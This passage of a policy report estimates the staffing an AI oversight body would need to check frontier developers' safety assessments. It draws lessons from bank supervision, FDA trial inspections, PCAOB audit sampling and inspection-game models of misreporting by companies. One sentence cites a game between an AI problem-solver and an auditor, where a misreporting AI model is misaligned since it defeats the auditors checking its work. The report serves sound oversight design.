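Most evidence on the value of extra supervisors is hard to interpret because agencies send more of them to banks that are already in trouble. A political decision in 1983 created a test that was less affected by this problem. Texas persuaded the national board to move the Federal Home Loan Bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. The office supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states. These associations took deposits and mainly made home loans.

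Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision department quit rather than move, and that the two remaining field agents divided almost 500 institutions between them. If each agent had 1,200 productive hours a year, each institution would get about five. Hiring was slow, and in 1986 the national board's chairman brought in 250 people from other districts for six weeks of intensive work, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche.

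*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared savings institutions in the district with others elsewhere. Those that had lost their supervisors made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close institutions that were already insolvent. An earlier version of the study found none of these patterns at similar institutions with a different supervisor, which suggests they weren't simply a result of the falling oil prices that hurt every Texas lender in the 1980s.

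That is strong evidence that supervision restrains risk-taking. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a 10% staff shortage, because the Dallas office lost nearly everyone who knew the institutions.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied smaller differences in supervision, using the Fed's records of its supervisors' hours. The largest banks in each Fed district get more hours than similar banks in districts with bigger banks, so some banks receive extra attention because of where they are. Those banks held safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns. Encouragingly, they did not grow more slowly or earn less. Being among the largest banks in a district may bring other advantages that the comparison missed.

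A bank twice as big as another also does not seem to need twice the supervisory hours. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, found large economies of scale when they estimated how the Fed weighs size and risk in dividing up its supervisors' hours. They also found that when the Fed moved supervisors to the largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis, average risk across all banks rose. An AI oversight body that sent most of its evaluators to the two leading developers might use their time efficiently and still make the industry as a whole riskier.

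None of these studies compares resident examiners with visiting ones, but some evidence suggests that distance matters. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* found that after a US regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), the effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor, which suggests that supervisors who can easily visit a bank pick up information that is not in its accounts. Shin's *The Effect of Off-Site Examination* found that when examinations went remote during the pandemic, banks far from their supervisor's office took on more risk than those nearby.

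### Silicon Valley Bank and the findings nobody enforced

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank with many technology companies as customers, failed in March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew about $42 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's review that April. The review is useful for judging whether more supervisors would have helped, because the Fed knew about many of the bank's problems before it failed.

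Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had reported serious weaknesses in its plans for a cash shortage in late 2021 and downgraded its management rating in 2022. The Fed was still preparing an enforcement action when the bank collapsed. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners had also noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but they had not yet issued a formal finding. When the bank's model showed it had exceeded its limit for this risk, managers lowered the reported risk by changing the model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay.

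A larger team might have helped the Fed understand SVB's interest-rate problem in 2020 or 2021, when the bank still had time to sell bonds without a ruinous loss. SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and the supervisors assigned to it did not keep up. Across the Fed, the number of supervisory staff fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

By 2022, extra examiners would have made less difference, because 31 findings were already open and they would mostly have added more. According to the review, slow decisions were to blame, and staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. A firm deadline for escalating uncorrected findings would have taken almost no staff time.

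SVB's failure can be used to argue for or against the 2026 standards. Many of the bank's open findings were about governance and procedures, and none addressed the financial risk that destroyed it, so examiners may well have been focusing on the wrong issues. But the new standards require examiners to show more evidence of probable harm before they issue a finding, and waiting for evidence was part of the problem at SVB. The argument against the standards seems more relevant to AI, where evaluators will rarely have a warning as clear as a bank's losses on bonds.

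### Fewer supervisors since 2025

In October 2025, Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr, announced that the Fed Board's supervision and regulation division would shrink by 30%, from 500 people to about 350, by the end of 2026. Banking Dive reports that Bowman hoped to do this mainly through departures, retirements and voluntary buyouts. The division directs supervision from Washington, but most of the Fed's examiners work for its regional banks, so the figure does not mean that 30% of examiners are leaving.

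Bowman wanted a flatter organization, according to Native Finance's *Federal Reserve Reducing Bank Supervision Staff By 30 Percent* (2025). Reuters' *Fed's Bowman plans to cut bank supervision unit by about 30%* explains that the Fed as a whole was already planning to cut about 10% of its workforce, in line with President Trump's effort to shrink the federal government. In Central Banking's *Bowman’s Fed may limp on by after staff cuts* (2026), former regulators said the job losses could make the division less efficient. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Fed was also loosening capital requirements and stress tests, so banks would have both fewer supervisors and less protection against losses.

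It is too early to know how the Fed's cuts will affect banks. When the NRC cut inspections, it had 25 years of falling accident indicators to support the decision, whereas the Fed announced its cuts less than three years after SVB failed.

### What embedding would cost at an AI company

Embedded evaluators can learn things that no report contains, such as which test result worried the engineers or which safeguard nobody has maintained. Bank supervisors can also act on what they learn, because they have powers that METR and Apollo Research lack. They have a legal right to stay, and they can order changes or close a bank that is about to fail. Banks must also pay them regardless of the findings, and fees from banks provide 95% of the OCC's revenue, according to ICBA.

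Bank supervisors also have more room for error than AI evaluators. If an examiner misses a bad loan, the bank's capital absorbs the loss, and if the bank fails anyway, the insurance fund protects most depositors. No similar protection exists if an AI evaluator misses a dangerous ability in a model that the company then releases.

The NRC's minimum gives a rough estimate of how many evaluators an on-site presence would require. Two resident evaluators at each of six AI companies would be 12 people. At 80% utilisation, they would supply 11,520 hours a year, a little over a third of the 31,200 hours of checking in the base example. Twenty-one visiting specialists could do the rest, so the total would still be 33 people.

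But this assumes that the residents spend all their time on scheduled checks. That would leave them little time to sit in on meetings, read logs or follow up on something an engineer mentioned at lunch, which is the main reason to put them there. If they kept half their time for this informal work, the body would need six more evaluators, or 39 in all.

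## How drug regulators check trials they did not run

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, works mostly from outside those companies, whereas bank supervisors learn about a bank by working inside it. A drug company designs, runs and pays for the trials of its own product. The FDA reviews the results and inspects a few of the trial sites. An AI evaluator who receives a developer's test results must also judge an experiment that someone else ran.

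### Who does what in a drug trial

The company, or sponsor, first writes a protocol that sets out which patients can take part, what treatment they will receive and how the trial will measure success. It sends the protocol to the FDA and may begin the trial 30 days later unless the agency puts it on hold. In its response to *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), an audit by the health department's Office of Inspector General, the FDA called this early review the most important step in protecting patients.

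A large trial takes place at dozens or hundreds of hospitals and clinics. At each site a clinical investigator, usually a doctor who also treats patients there, carries out the protocol. The sponsor has to monitor the sites and often hires a contract research organisation to do it. Monitors compare patients' records with the data each site reports. A separate ethics committee approves the protocol and reviews the trial at least once a year.

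When the trial is over, the sponsor applies for permission to sell the drug. FDA doctors and statisticians analyse the data, including the results for individual patients, while FDA inspectors visit selected trial sites.

The monitors work for the sponsor, but the sponsor usually wants them to find a dishonest site, because a doctor who invents patients could ruin an application that took years to prepare. An AI company has less reason to want bad news about its own tests, since it would then have to delay the model.

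### How many sites the FDA inspects

The HHS auditors estimated that the FDA inspected 1% of trial sites between fiscal years 2000 and 2005. The agency made 2,856 inspections that included a site visit, and Fox News' *Clinical Trial Inspections Overlooked, Study Finds* gives the estimated number of sites as 350,000. The percentage is rough because the FDA had no complete list of trials, so the auditors worked from a sample of 107 in another agency's registry.

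When Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the programme again in *Clinical Research* (2024), the FDA still had no such list, so there is no recent percentage to compare with the old one. The latest count, from the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*, is 1,076 inspections classified that year, including 609 of clinical investigators.

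Inspection rates are higher than 1% for trials that support a new product. Before authorising three COVID-19 products, the FDA inspected 9 of 153 sites (6%) in Pfizer's vaccine trial, 10 of 99 (10%) in Moderna's and 5 of 73 (7%) for the antiviral remdesivir, according to Medical Xpress' *Investigation raises concerns about poor FDA oversight of clinical trials* (2022).

The FDA generally inspects three to five clinical investigators for each application. A software tool ranks all the investigators in the application on 23 risk factors, including how many patients they enrolled, how well the drug appeared to work at their site, and any deaths or complaints. FDA staff then choose whom to inspect from the ranking. European regulators seem to choose fewer. *Comparison of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Processes for Marketing Applications* looked at 55 applications that both agencies had inspected,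 and found that the FDA inspected a median of four investigators per application and the European Medicines Agency inspected two.

Choosing which sites to inspect by their enrolment has caught at least one serious fraud. *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007), by the former FDA reviewer David Ross, describes a large antibiotic trial in which the agency made a routine inspection of the doctor who had enrolled the most patients. The inspector found that she had invented some of those patients, and she went to prison. The FDA then inspected nine other sites with high enrolment and found serious violations there too.

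### What inspectors compare

Inspectors check the submitted data against the source records (the original notes, laboratory results and consent forms kept at the site). Suppose an applicant reports that a patient took a drug for 12 weeks without side effects. An inspector can look for evidence that the patient existed, met the entry criteria and signed the consent form before treatment began. The hospital chart might also show an admission in week eight that the site never reported.

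The inspector writes a report and recommends one of three classifications, ranging from no action to official action. Reviewers at headquarters make the final decision. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) covers 2,836 routine inspections between 2017 and 2023. Only nine (0.3%) received the most serious classification, and another 18.5% found lesser problems.

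These figures could mean that most trials are well run, that routine inspections miss serious faults, or both. The FDA normally announces a routine inspection in advance, which gives a site time to put its records in order. It usually doesn't announce inspections that follow a complaint. McGuire and colleagues, who work at the FDA, note that these inspections produce most of the serious classifications.

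GAO found that headquarters also downgraded nearly 60% of the inspections for which inspectors had recommended official action between fiscal years 2012 and 2020. Headquarters sometimes had good reason, for example when a site later produced a missing document or when the protocol was too vague to show that the site had violated it. But inspectors told GAO that they had only five days to complete a report recommending official action, compared with 30 days for other reports. An AI oversight body should allow more time for serious findings than for others, because they need more evidence.

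The classifications understate what the inspections achieve, because reviewers can act on a problem without penalising the site. In a preliminary FDA analysis of brand-name drug applications with inspections, reviewers recommended steps such as excluding data or asking for more information for 21% of the applications.

During the pandemic the FDA replaced some visits with remote assessments, in which staff requested documents and held video meetings. It completed 35 remote assessments of clinical investigators in 2021 and none in 2024. Seven of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed said that obtaining and reading the documents could take at least as long as a visit. Some also pointed out that a site had time to edit or create documents before sending them. AI evaluators face the same risk if they have to request each log from the company, and they could reduce it by searching the company's systems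 themselves.

### Why a few inspections can be enough

The FDA can manage with few inspections because other rules make false data harder to produce and riskier to submit. The table compares the main rules with those for frontier AI.

| Safeguard | Drug trials | Frontier AI assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Plan filed before the test | Yes, for new drugs tested in the US | No, only a general safety framework |
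| Mandatory records | Yes, but not for most generic-drug studies | Partly, under EU documentation rules |
| Raw data for the reviewer | Yes, down to individual patients | By agreement, or on request in the EU |
| Criminal liability for lying | Yes, for knowingly false statements to the FDA | Only if the company lies to a federal agency; California's law sets civil penalties |
| Power to reject the product | Yes | In the EU, but not in the US |

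The FDA's power to reject a drug matters most. A drug can't be sold until its sponsor shows that it is safe and effective, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that a suspicious result is false. It can exclude a doubtful site's data and recalculate the result, ask for another study, or refuse the application. Most AI evaluators are in a weaker position, like patent examiners, who have to find a reason to refuse an application.

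Filing the plan in advance would be the easiest drug-trial safeguard to apply to AI. A developer could tell evaluators which tests it would run, how many attempts the model would get, and which results would count as dangerous. Evaluators could then compare the plan with the final report and the computer logs. If the logs showed eight runs of a test and the report described five, the developer would have to explain the other three. The comparison would take evaluators a few hours per assessment and make it harder for developers to report only the most reassuring runs.

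Drug regulators can also compare results across separate sites, an advantage that no rule can give to AI testing. The 153 sites in Pfizer's trial were separate institutions following the same protocol, so if one had invented its data, the FDA could have excluded that site's data and kept the rest. At an AI company, a single team may run every test of a model for dangerous biological knowledge. If that team sets up the model incorrectly, all of its results may be wrong, and evaluators will have no unaffected results to compare them with.

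### How Cetero Research deceived its inspectors

At a laboratory in Houston, the contract research company Cetero Research analysed samples from drug studies. Much of its work was for makers of generic drugs, who have to show that the body absorbs their product in the same way as the original. Garver and Seife's ProPublica article *FDA Let Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* (2013) reports that the FDA inspector Patrick Stone had visited the laboratory many times over the previous decade for routine inspections.

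Stone went back with two colleagues in May 2010 because a former employee had accused the company of manipulating data. Staff brought out boxes of records from about 1,400 studies. The FDA later cited at least 1,900 instances from April 2005 to June 2009 in which the records named technicians who were not at the laboratory at the time.

The FDA had approved about 100 drugs on sale in the United States, 81 of them generics, at least partly on the basis of Cetero's tests. In July 2011, more than a year after the inspection, the FDA told drug companies to repeat or recheck the affected studies. It left the drugs on the market in the meantime and didn't publish their names.

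More inspections of the same kind might not have exposed Cetero any sooner, since Stone had already been there so often. Comparing the laboratory's records with its attendance records probably would have, and an earlier complaint might have too. The FDA's drug centre receives 600 to 800 reports of possible misconduct or other violations a year, mostly from the ethics committees, which have to report them. An AI oversight body could assign one or two people to complaints from company staff before hiring more people for routine checks.

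The law also limits what inspectors can do about studies like Cetero's. Most studies for generic drugs are exempt from the rules that require researchers to follow a protocol and keep records. Inspectors who find lapses in either usually can't cite them as violations, and the FDA generally can't bar the laboratory from future research. Hiring more inspectors would not change these limits. The agency put a revision of the rules on its agenda in 2020 but had postponed the draft five times by the end of 2023.

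### Industry fees and the deadlines that came with them

Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's review work. Under a 1992 law, a company pays a fee when it applies to sell a brand-name drug, and a 2012 law introduced similar fees for generics. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. At the $250,000 per employee assumed earlier, that would pay for about 19 employees for a year.

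Fees on this scale would easily pay for AI evaluators. The 33 evaluators in the base example would cost about $8.3 million a year, or roughly $344,000 for each of 24 released models. A fee per model would also tie funding to workload, as Khan suggests.

In return for the fees, the FDA agrees to performance goals that it negotiates with the industry. It aims to finish most reviews of new drugs, including any inspections, within ten months of filing, or six months for priority drugs. When inspectors are scarce, the agency does the inspections tied to these goals first and postpones its checks on the ethics committees that protect patients in ongoing trials. A fee-funded AI body could likewise meet its deadlines for new models while neglecting the models that companies use only internally.

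The FDA's fees have also not solved its shortage of inspectors. The number of authorised trial inspectors fell from 116 in fiscal year 2018 to 109 in 2023. Officials told GAO this was because funding for the inspection office had stagnated while salaries rose.

### Are approvals just before a deadline less safe?

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether the deadlines led to worse decisions. They found that after the 1992 law, the FDA made many more of its approvals in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious.

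The FDA immediately disputed the data. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and that its official Douglas Throckmorton said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group was small and perhaps unusual. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter conceded some of the errors but stood by his conclusion and said the FDA's own records also contained errors. In his revised figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems.

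Fifteen per cent of 88 drugs is only about 13, so a few corrections could change the result considerably. Even the original estimate for withdrawals was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Difficult applications also take longer to review, so some drugs approved near a deadline may have been riskier from the start.

Later studies strengthen the concern. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three new co-authors again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), Cohen, Gurun and Li examined informal deadlines. They found that regulators in several countries approved more drugs in December, at the end of a month and before major holidays, and that those drugs were later associated with more harm to patients. Holidays have no obvious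 connection with how difficult a drug is to assess, so hurried reviews are a more likely explanation for these results.

Evaluators under OpenAI's proposed rule would have a stronger reason to hurry than FDA reviewers do, because the developer could release the model if the evaluators missed their deadline.

### The shortage of inspectors

The FDA had 102 trial inspectors in fiscal year 2023, and officials told GAO it needed about 220. Between 2018 and 2023 an average of 13% left each year, some for better-paid jobs in the drug industry. Travel was another problem, since the FDA's job advertisements say inspectors spend half their time away. About 30% of inspections of clinical investigators finished later than headquarters had requested.

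The agency hired 23 trial inspectors in 2023 and filled most of the vacancies, but this didn't immediately restore its capacity. A new inspector needs up to a year of preparation before doing basic inspections alone, and two or three years before doing foreign ones. Experienced inspectors spend some of their time training new ones. A new AI oversight body will have few experienced evaluators to train the others, so in its first year it should expect less work from each person than the staffing formula assumes.

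A separate group of FDA inspectors checks drug factories. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) found that vacancies in this group rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. In the main pool of about 230 positions, the FDA hired 105 people and lost 105 over just under three years. Seven of its nine inspector positions in China were vacant. The FDA had plans to improve pay and training but none that fully dealt with travel and workload, partly because lighter schedules would mean fewer inspections.

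In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but spare reviewers and inspectors. The layoffs still included some staff who supported inspectors, such as people who arranged their travel. The number of research-related inspections does not seem to have fallen. *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts more than 1,000 in fiscal year 2024 and more than 1,000 again in 2025, before that year's count was complete. That is reassuring, but an agency can keep its total up for a while by doing shorter inspections or travelling less, and the total doesn't show how many experienced inspectors have left.

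### What this kind of inspection would save

The FDA's figures suggest that such an inspection takes roughly 115 hours, including travel and writing up. This assumes that the 102 inspectors did all 1,076 inspections the agency classified in fiscal year 2024, or between ten and eleven each, in a 1,200-hour year. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because other FDA experts did some of the work.

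The base example allowed 400 hours to re-perform each assessment. If evaluators instead spent 115 hours checking each of those 60 assessments against its source records, the body would need 15 people rather than 33. But they would learn only whether the developer had reported its tests accurately, not whether the tests were too easy or whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities.

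Combining these methods would keep some of the saving in staff. If the evaluators re-performed 24 of the 240 assessments, inspected the source records of another 36 and reviewed documents for the rest, the body would need 22 people. The developers would also have to keep complete logs and let the evaluators search them.

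## Choosing which assessments to check

The 33 evaluators in the base example have time to re-perform 60 of the year's 240 assessments. They could choose the 60 at random, pick the ones that look riskiest, or let the developers suggest some. Random choice is the natural starting point because it lets a planner calculate how likely the checks are to find a problem.

### The chance of finding a fault

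Suppose that k of N assessments contain a serious fault, that evaluators check n of the N at random, and that a check always reveals a fault if there is one. The detection probability is then the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty assessment. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n items from N, and C(N − k, n) of them avoid every faulty item. Since all the choices are equally likely:

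detection probability = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Taking the faulty assessments one at a time gives a simpler version. With 60 of 240 checked, the first faulty one escapes with probability 180/240. If it does, 179 unchecked places remain among the other 239, so the second escapes with probability 179/239, and so on. Each of these fractions is close to 1 − n/N, which is 0.75 here. Therefore:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

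With 12 faulty assessments, the exact formula gives 97.1% and the approximation 96.8%. With only one, both give 25%.

The next table also shows how many assessments the evaluators would have to re-perform for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. It then gives the number of people needed to do that and, as in the base example, to review the documents for the remaining assessments.

| Faulty assessments among 240 | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Evaluators needed |
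|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 97% | 52 | 30 |
| 6 | 83% | 94 | 46 |
| 3 | 58% | 151 | 67 |
| 1 | 25% | 228 | 96 |

Thirty people could therefore check a random sample large enough to show that developers' work is often careless. Finding a single wrong assessment takes 96 people, nearly as many as re-performing every assessment, because a sample of moderate size would probably miss it.

Suppose instead that all 60 checks find nothing. If a fraction p of assessments is faulty, the chance of n clean checks in a row is about (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule works well when n is above 30 or so. After 60 clean checks, evaluators can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of assessments are faulty, or about 12 of the 240. The rule slightly overstates the limit here because the sample covers a quarter of the total. With the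 exact formula, evaluators can rule out 11 or more faulty assessments at the same confidence. When the body announces a clean year, it should mention that as many as ten assessments could still be faulty.

### Checks that miss the fault

Real checks miss some faults. If a check reveals a fault with probability d, the approximation becomes 1 − (1 − dn/N)^k. When d is 50%, the chance of finding at least one of 12 faults falls from 97% to about 80%, and the chance of finding a single fault falls to 12.5%. Finding no faults in a sample of 60 would then be compatible with a fault rate of about 10%.

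*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises a deficient control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The book concludes that raising the detection rate or targeting inspections better would improve these odds more effectively than adding auditors. But the formula multiplies the detection rate by the number of inspections, so a 10% increase in either has the same effect. The conclusion therefore depends on improving checks costing less than adding them, which may be true of automated tests of data controls but is less obviously true of frontier-model evaluations.

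The three-year figure also assumes that each audit has a fresh chance of catching the deficiency. If the auditors missed it because their method can't detect that kind of problem, they will miss it again next year.

Choosing between document review and re-performance partly means choosing d, the chance that a check catches a fault. In the base example, document review takes 40 hours and re-performance takes 400, so evaluators can review ten assessments in the time it takes to re-perform one. Document review therefore finds more faults per hour if it is more than a tenth as likely as re-performance to catch each one. It probably is for missing records and sums that don't add up, but probably not for cases where the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability. Reviewing more reports won't help with those cases, because document review's d is close to zero.

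An oversight body can estimate d instead of guessing it. A second team could repeat a few checks without seeing the first team's results, or managers could plant known faults in old assessments and count how many the evaluators find. Either would use some of the hours available for checking each year, but without an estimate of d the body can't interpret a clean sample.

### Random or targeted

Experienced evaluators will have some idea of where the faults are. Suppose they score all 240 assessments for risk, and the 60 with the highest scores contain half the faults. Checking those 60 instead of 60 chosen at random doubles the chance of finding any given fault, from 25% to 50%. But a developer that works out the scoring method could ensure its weakest work gets low risk scores. The table compares three ways to allocate 60 checks, again assuming that a check never misses a fault.

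| Selection | Chance of finding a single fault if the scores work | Chance if the developer keeps the fault out of the targeted group |
|---|---|---|
| 60 random | 25% | 25% |
| 60 highest-scoring | 50% | 0% |
| 45 highest-scoring, 15 random from the rest | 42% | 8% |

The evidence that targeting can work well comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator that doubled the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and the plants that received them complied only slightly more than the others.

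The regulator normally concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. Those might get ten a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues ran simulations with a model fitted to the experiment and estimated that inspections the regulator assigned itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. The experimental results point the same way. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the extra inspections more than doubled a plant's chance of being cited for a violation, but the regulator was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters. An AI oversight body that doubled its random checks might likewise find many more problems without finding the most dangerous ones.

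The regulator managed this with poor information about how much each plant polluted, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. But the regulator had seen the same plants many times. A new AI oversight body will have no such history, so it can't assume that its first risk scores will work as well.

Random checks can show whether the scores work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects the auditors of listed companies, uses both random and targeted checks. Its staff check other people's checks, as AI evaluators do. In 2025 they examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). They have usually inspected 50 to 60 audits a year at each of the Big Four accounting firms and about 30 at firms in the next tier, according to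 NACD's *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member*.

At the firms it inspects every year, the PCAOB chooses about three-quarters of the audits by risk and between 16% and 21% at random. A specialist team picks the rest to look into emerging problems. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) compares what the two main methods found:

| Share of inspected audits | Random, 2023 | Risk-based, 2023 | Random, 2024 | Risk-based, 2024 |
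|---|---|---|---|---|
| With at least one deficiency | 67% | 67% | 76% | 74% |
| With a serious deficiency | 39% | 40% | 19% | 37% |

The PCAOB could tell whether its targeting worked only because it also inspected a random group of audits. A deficiency is serious if the auditor signed its report without enough evidence for its opinion. In 2023, targeted audits had serious deficiencies no more often than randomly selected ones. In 2024, they had them about twice as often, although the random group is small and part of the change may be luck. Targeting made no difference in either year to how often inspectors found deficiencies of any kind.

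Evaluators also can't use targeted checks to estimate how common faults are. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns that results from selected audits may not represent a firm's work as a whole. The Center represents the audit industry, so it has an interest in saying this, but it is right. The rule of three applies only to the random part of a sample. If all 15 random checks in the 45 and 15 split above were clean, the fault rate among the untargeted assessments could still be as high as about 18%.

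### Who draws the sample, and what the company knows

Under the PCAOB's current procedures, an inspected firm "has no opportunity to limit or influence" the selection. An AI oversight body needs the same rule and a complete list of assessments to select from. An assessment that the developer leaves off the list cannot be selected, however large the sample. The FDA has had this problem with clinical trials. Evaluators could check the list against the developer's computing records, which should show any large test run.

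The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, would use each audit firm's internal assessments to identify the clients and topics that deserve more scrutiny, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Companies often know where their weak points are, so their assessments are worth using. But a firm could learn to steer inspectors away from a problem by rating it as safe. AI evaluators could avoid this by using a developer's own risk ratings to add items to the sample but never to remove them.

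How much warning to give is a separate decision. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied large accounting firms' inspections of their own staff. These inspections are often predictable, and audit teams put extra effort into the audits that end up being inspected. The extra effort makes a good rating more likely, and some evidence suggests that the clients' financial reports improve that year. After a good rating, the teams' effort falls back, according to the working-paper version. So a predictable inspection improves the work inspected, but its result is weak evidence of the quality of other work.

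Complete surprise is rarely possible in AI evaluation. To re-perform a test, evaluators need access to the right version of the model and enough computing power, and someone at the company has to arrange both. But the company only needs to know the date in advance. Evaluators can wait to tell it which assessment they have chosen until it has finished and locked the records for all of them. The PCAOB has moved in this direction by cutting the time an auditor has to assemble its final file from 45 days to 14, partly to reduce the opportunity for improper changes. It also sometimes picks an audit from a previous year so that firms can't assume their old files will go unchecked.

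### Assessments to check every time

Sampling makes sense when a missed fault is tolerable and evaluators can find the next one, but a few assessments are too important for that. If a developer wrongly concludes that its most capable model can't help someone make a biological weapon, a 25% chance of noticing the error is far too low. Evaluators should check such an assessment every time and finish before the model is released. The PCAOB inspects audits after the auditor has signed them, usually within seven months, and an AI company may have replaced the model by then.

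Checking each developer's most capable new model in all four risk areas would take 24 of the 60 re-performances, leaving 36 for a random sample of the other 216 assessments. If one of those 216 were faulty, the chance of finding it would fall from 25% to 17%, which seems an acceptable reduction.

The decision to deploy such a model also belongs on the list, because it can be wrong even when every test behind it is accurate. A company might measure a dangerous ability correctly and then rely on a safeguard that nobody has tried to break. Other candidates are the first use of a much stronger model inside the company, a result just below the developer's danger threshold, and any assessment that follows a serious incident. The list should be short, since each addition leaves fewer checks for everything else.

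### When honest reporting pays

Checks can also improve the assessments that nobody checks, if developers fear being caught. In the simplest model, a company compares what it would gain by misreporting with the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Misreporting is a bad bet when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by hiding a bad result and releasing its model on time. If the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to outweigh that gain on average. It has to exceed $200 million if the chance is 5%, and $1 billion if it is 1%. If evaluators sample 25% of assessments but recognise only half the faults in them, the chance of detection is 12.5% and the penalty has to exceed $80 million.

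California's law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. With a 25% chance of detection, a fine of that size deters misreporting only when the gain is below $250,000, and even certain detection would not deter a company that expected to gain $2 million. Besides the fine, a company might lose customers or be sued by investors. For a large AI company, these losses could be much bigger than any fine in current law, but they depend on the public learning what happened, so an evaluator that can publish its findings deters more than one that can't.

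Random sampling is also less likely to catch a company that misreports once than one that does it often. A random sample of 60 out of 240 assessments will almost certainly include at least one of 12 falsified ones, but a company that falsifies only the most valuable assessment has a 75% chance of escaping. Sampling is therefore least likely to deter the most tempting falsification, which is another reason to check the most important assessments every time.

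The calculation so far uses a fixed sampling rate, but evaluators can change the rate in response to what companies do. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is following the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, if one happens anyway, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

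Suppose again that a company gains $10 million from a false report, and that the penalty if it is caught is $40 million. A check costs the evaluator $100,000, and catching a false report is worth $2 million to it. If companies falsify more than 5% of reports, the average check is worth more than it costs, so the evaluator checks more. Once it checks more than 25% of reports, misreporting loses money on average, so companies report honestly. Checks then find nothing, so the evaluator cuts back, and misreporting becomes profitable again. The two sides are in balance only when the evaluator checks 25% of reports and companies falsify 5% of them.

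If the penalty doubles to $80 million, the evaluator needs to check only 12.5% of reports to make misreporting unprofitable, so it halves its checks. But the rate of misreporting stays at 5%, because it depends on the evaluator's costs and benefits, which haven't changed. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same result for a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that checks it.

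The paradox is a reason for legislatures to be wary of raising fines while cutting the inspection budget, but it shouldn't be taken to mean that fines are useless. In the laboratory experiments that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites, inspectors inspected less when punishments were higher, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. An oversight body can also avoid the problem by committing to a sampling rate in advance. If the law required it to check 30% of reports, the expected penalty in the original example would be $12 million, and misreporting would lose money however few faults the body had found recently.

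Penalties deter only if someone imposes them. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 PCAOB enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before the chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. An accounting firm that noticed the change had less to fear from an inspection, even if inspectors were just as likely to find its mistakes.

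### Whether inspections change what companies do

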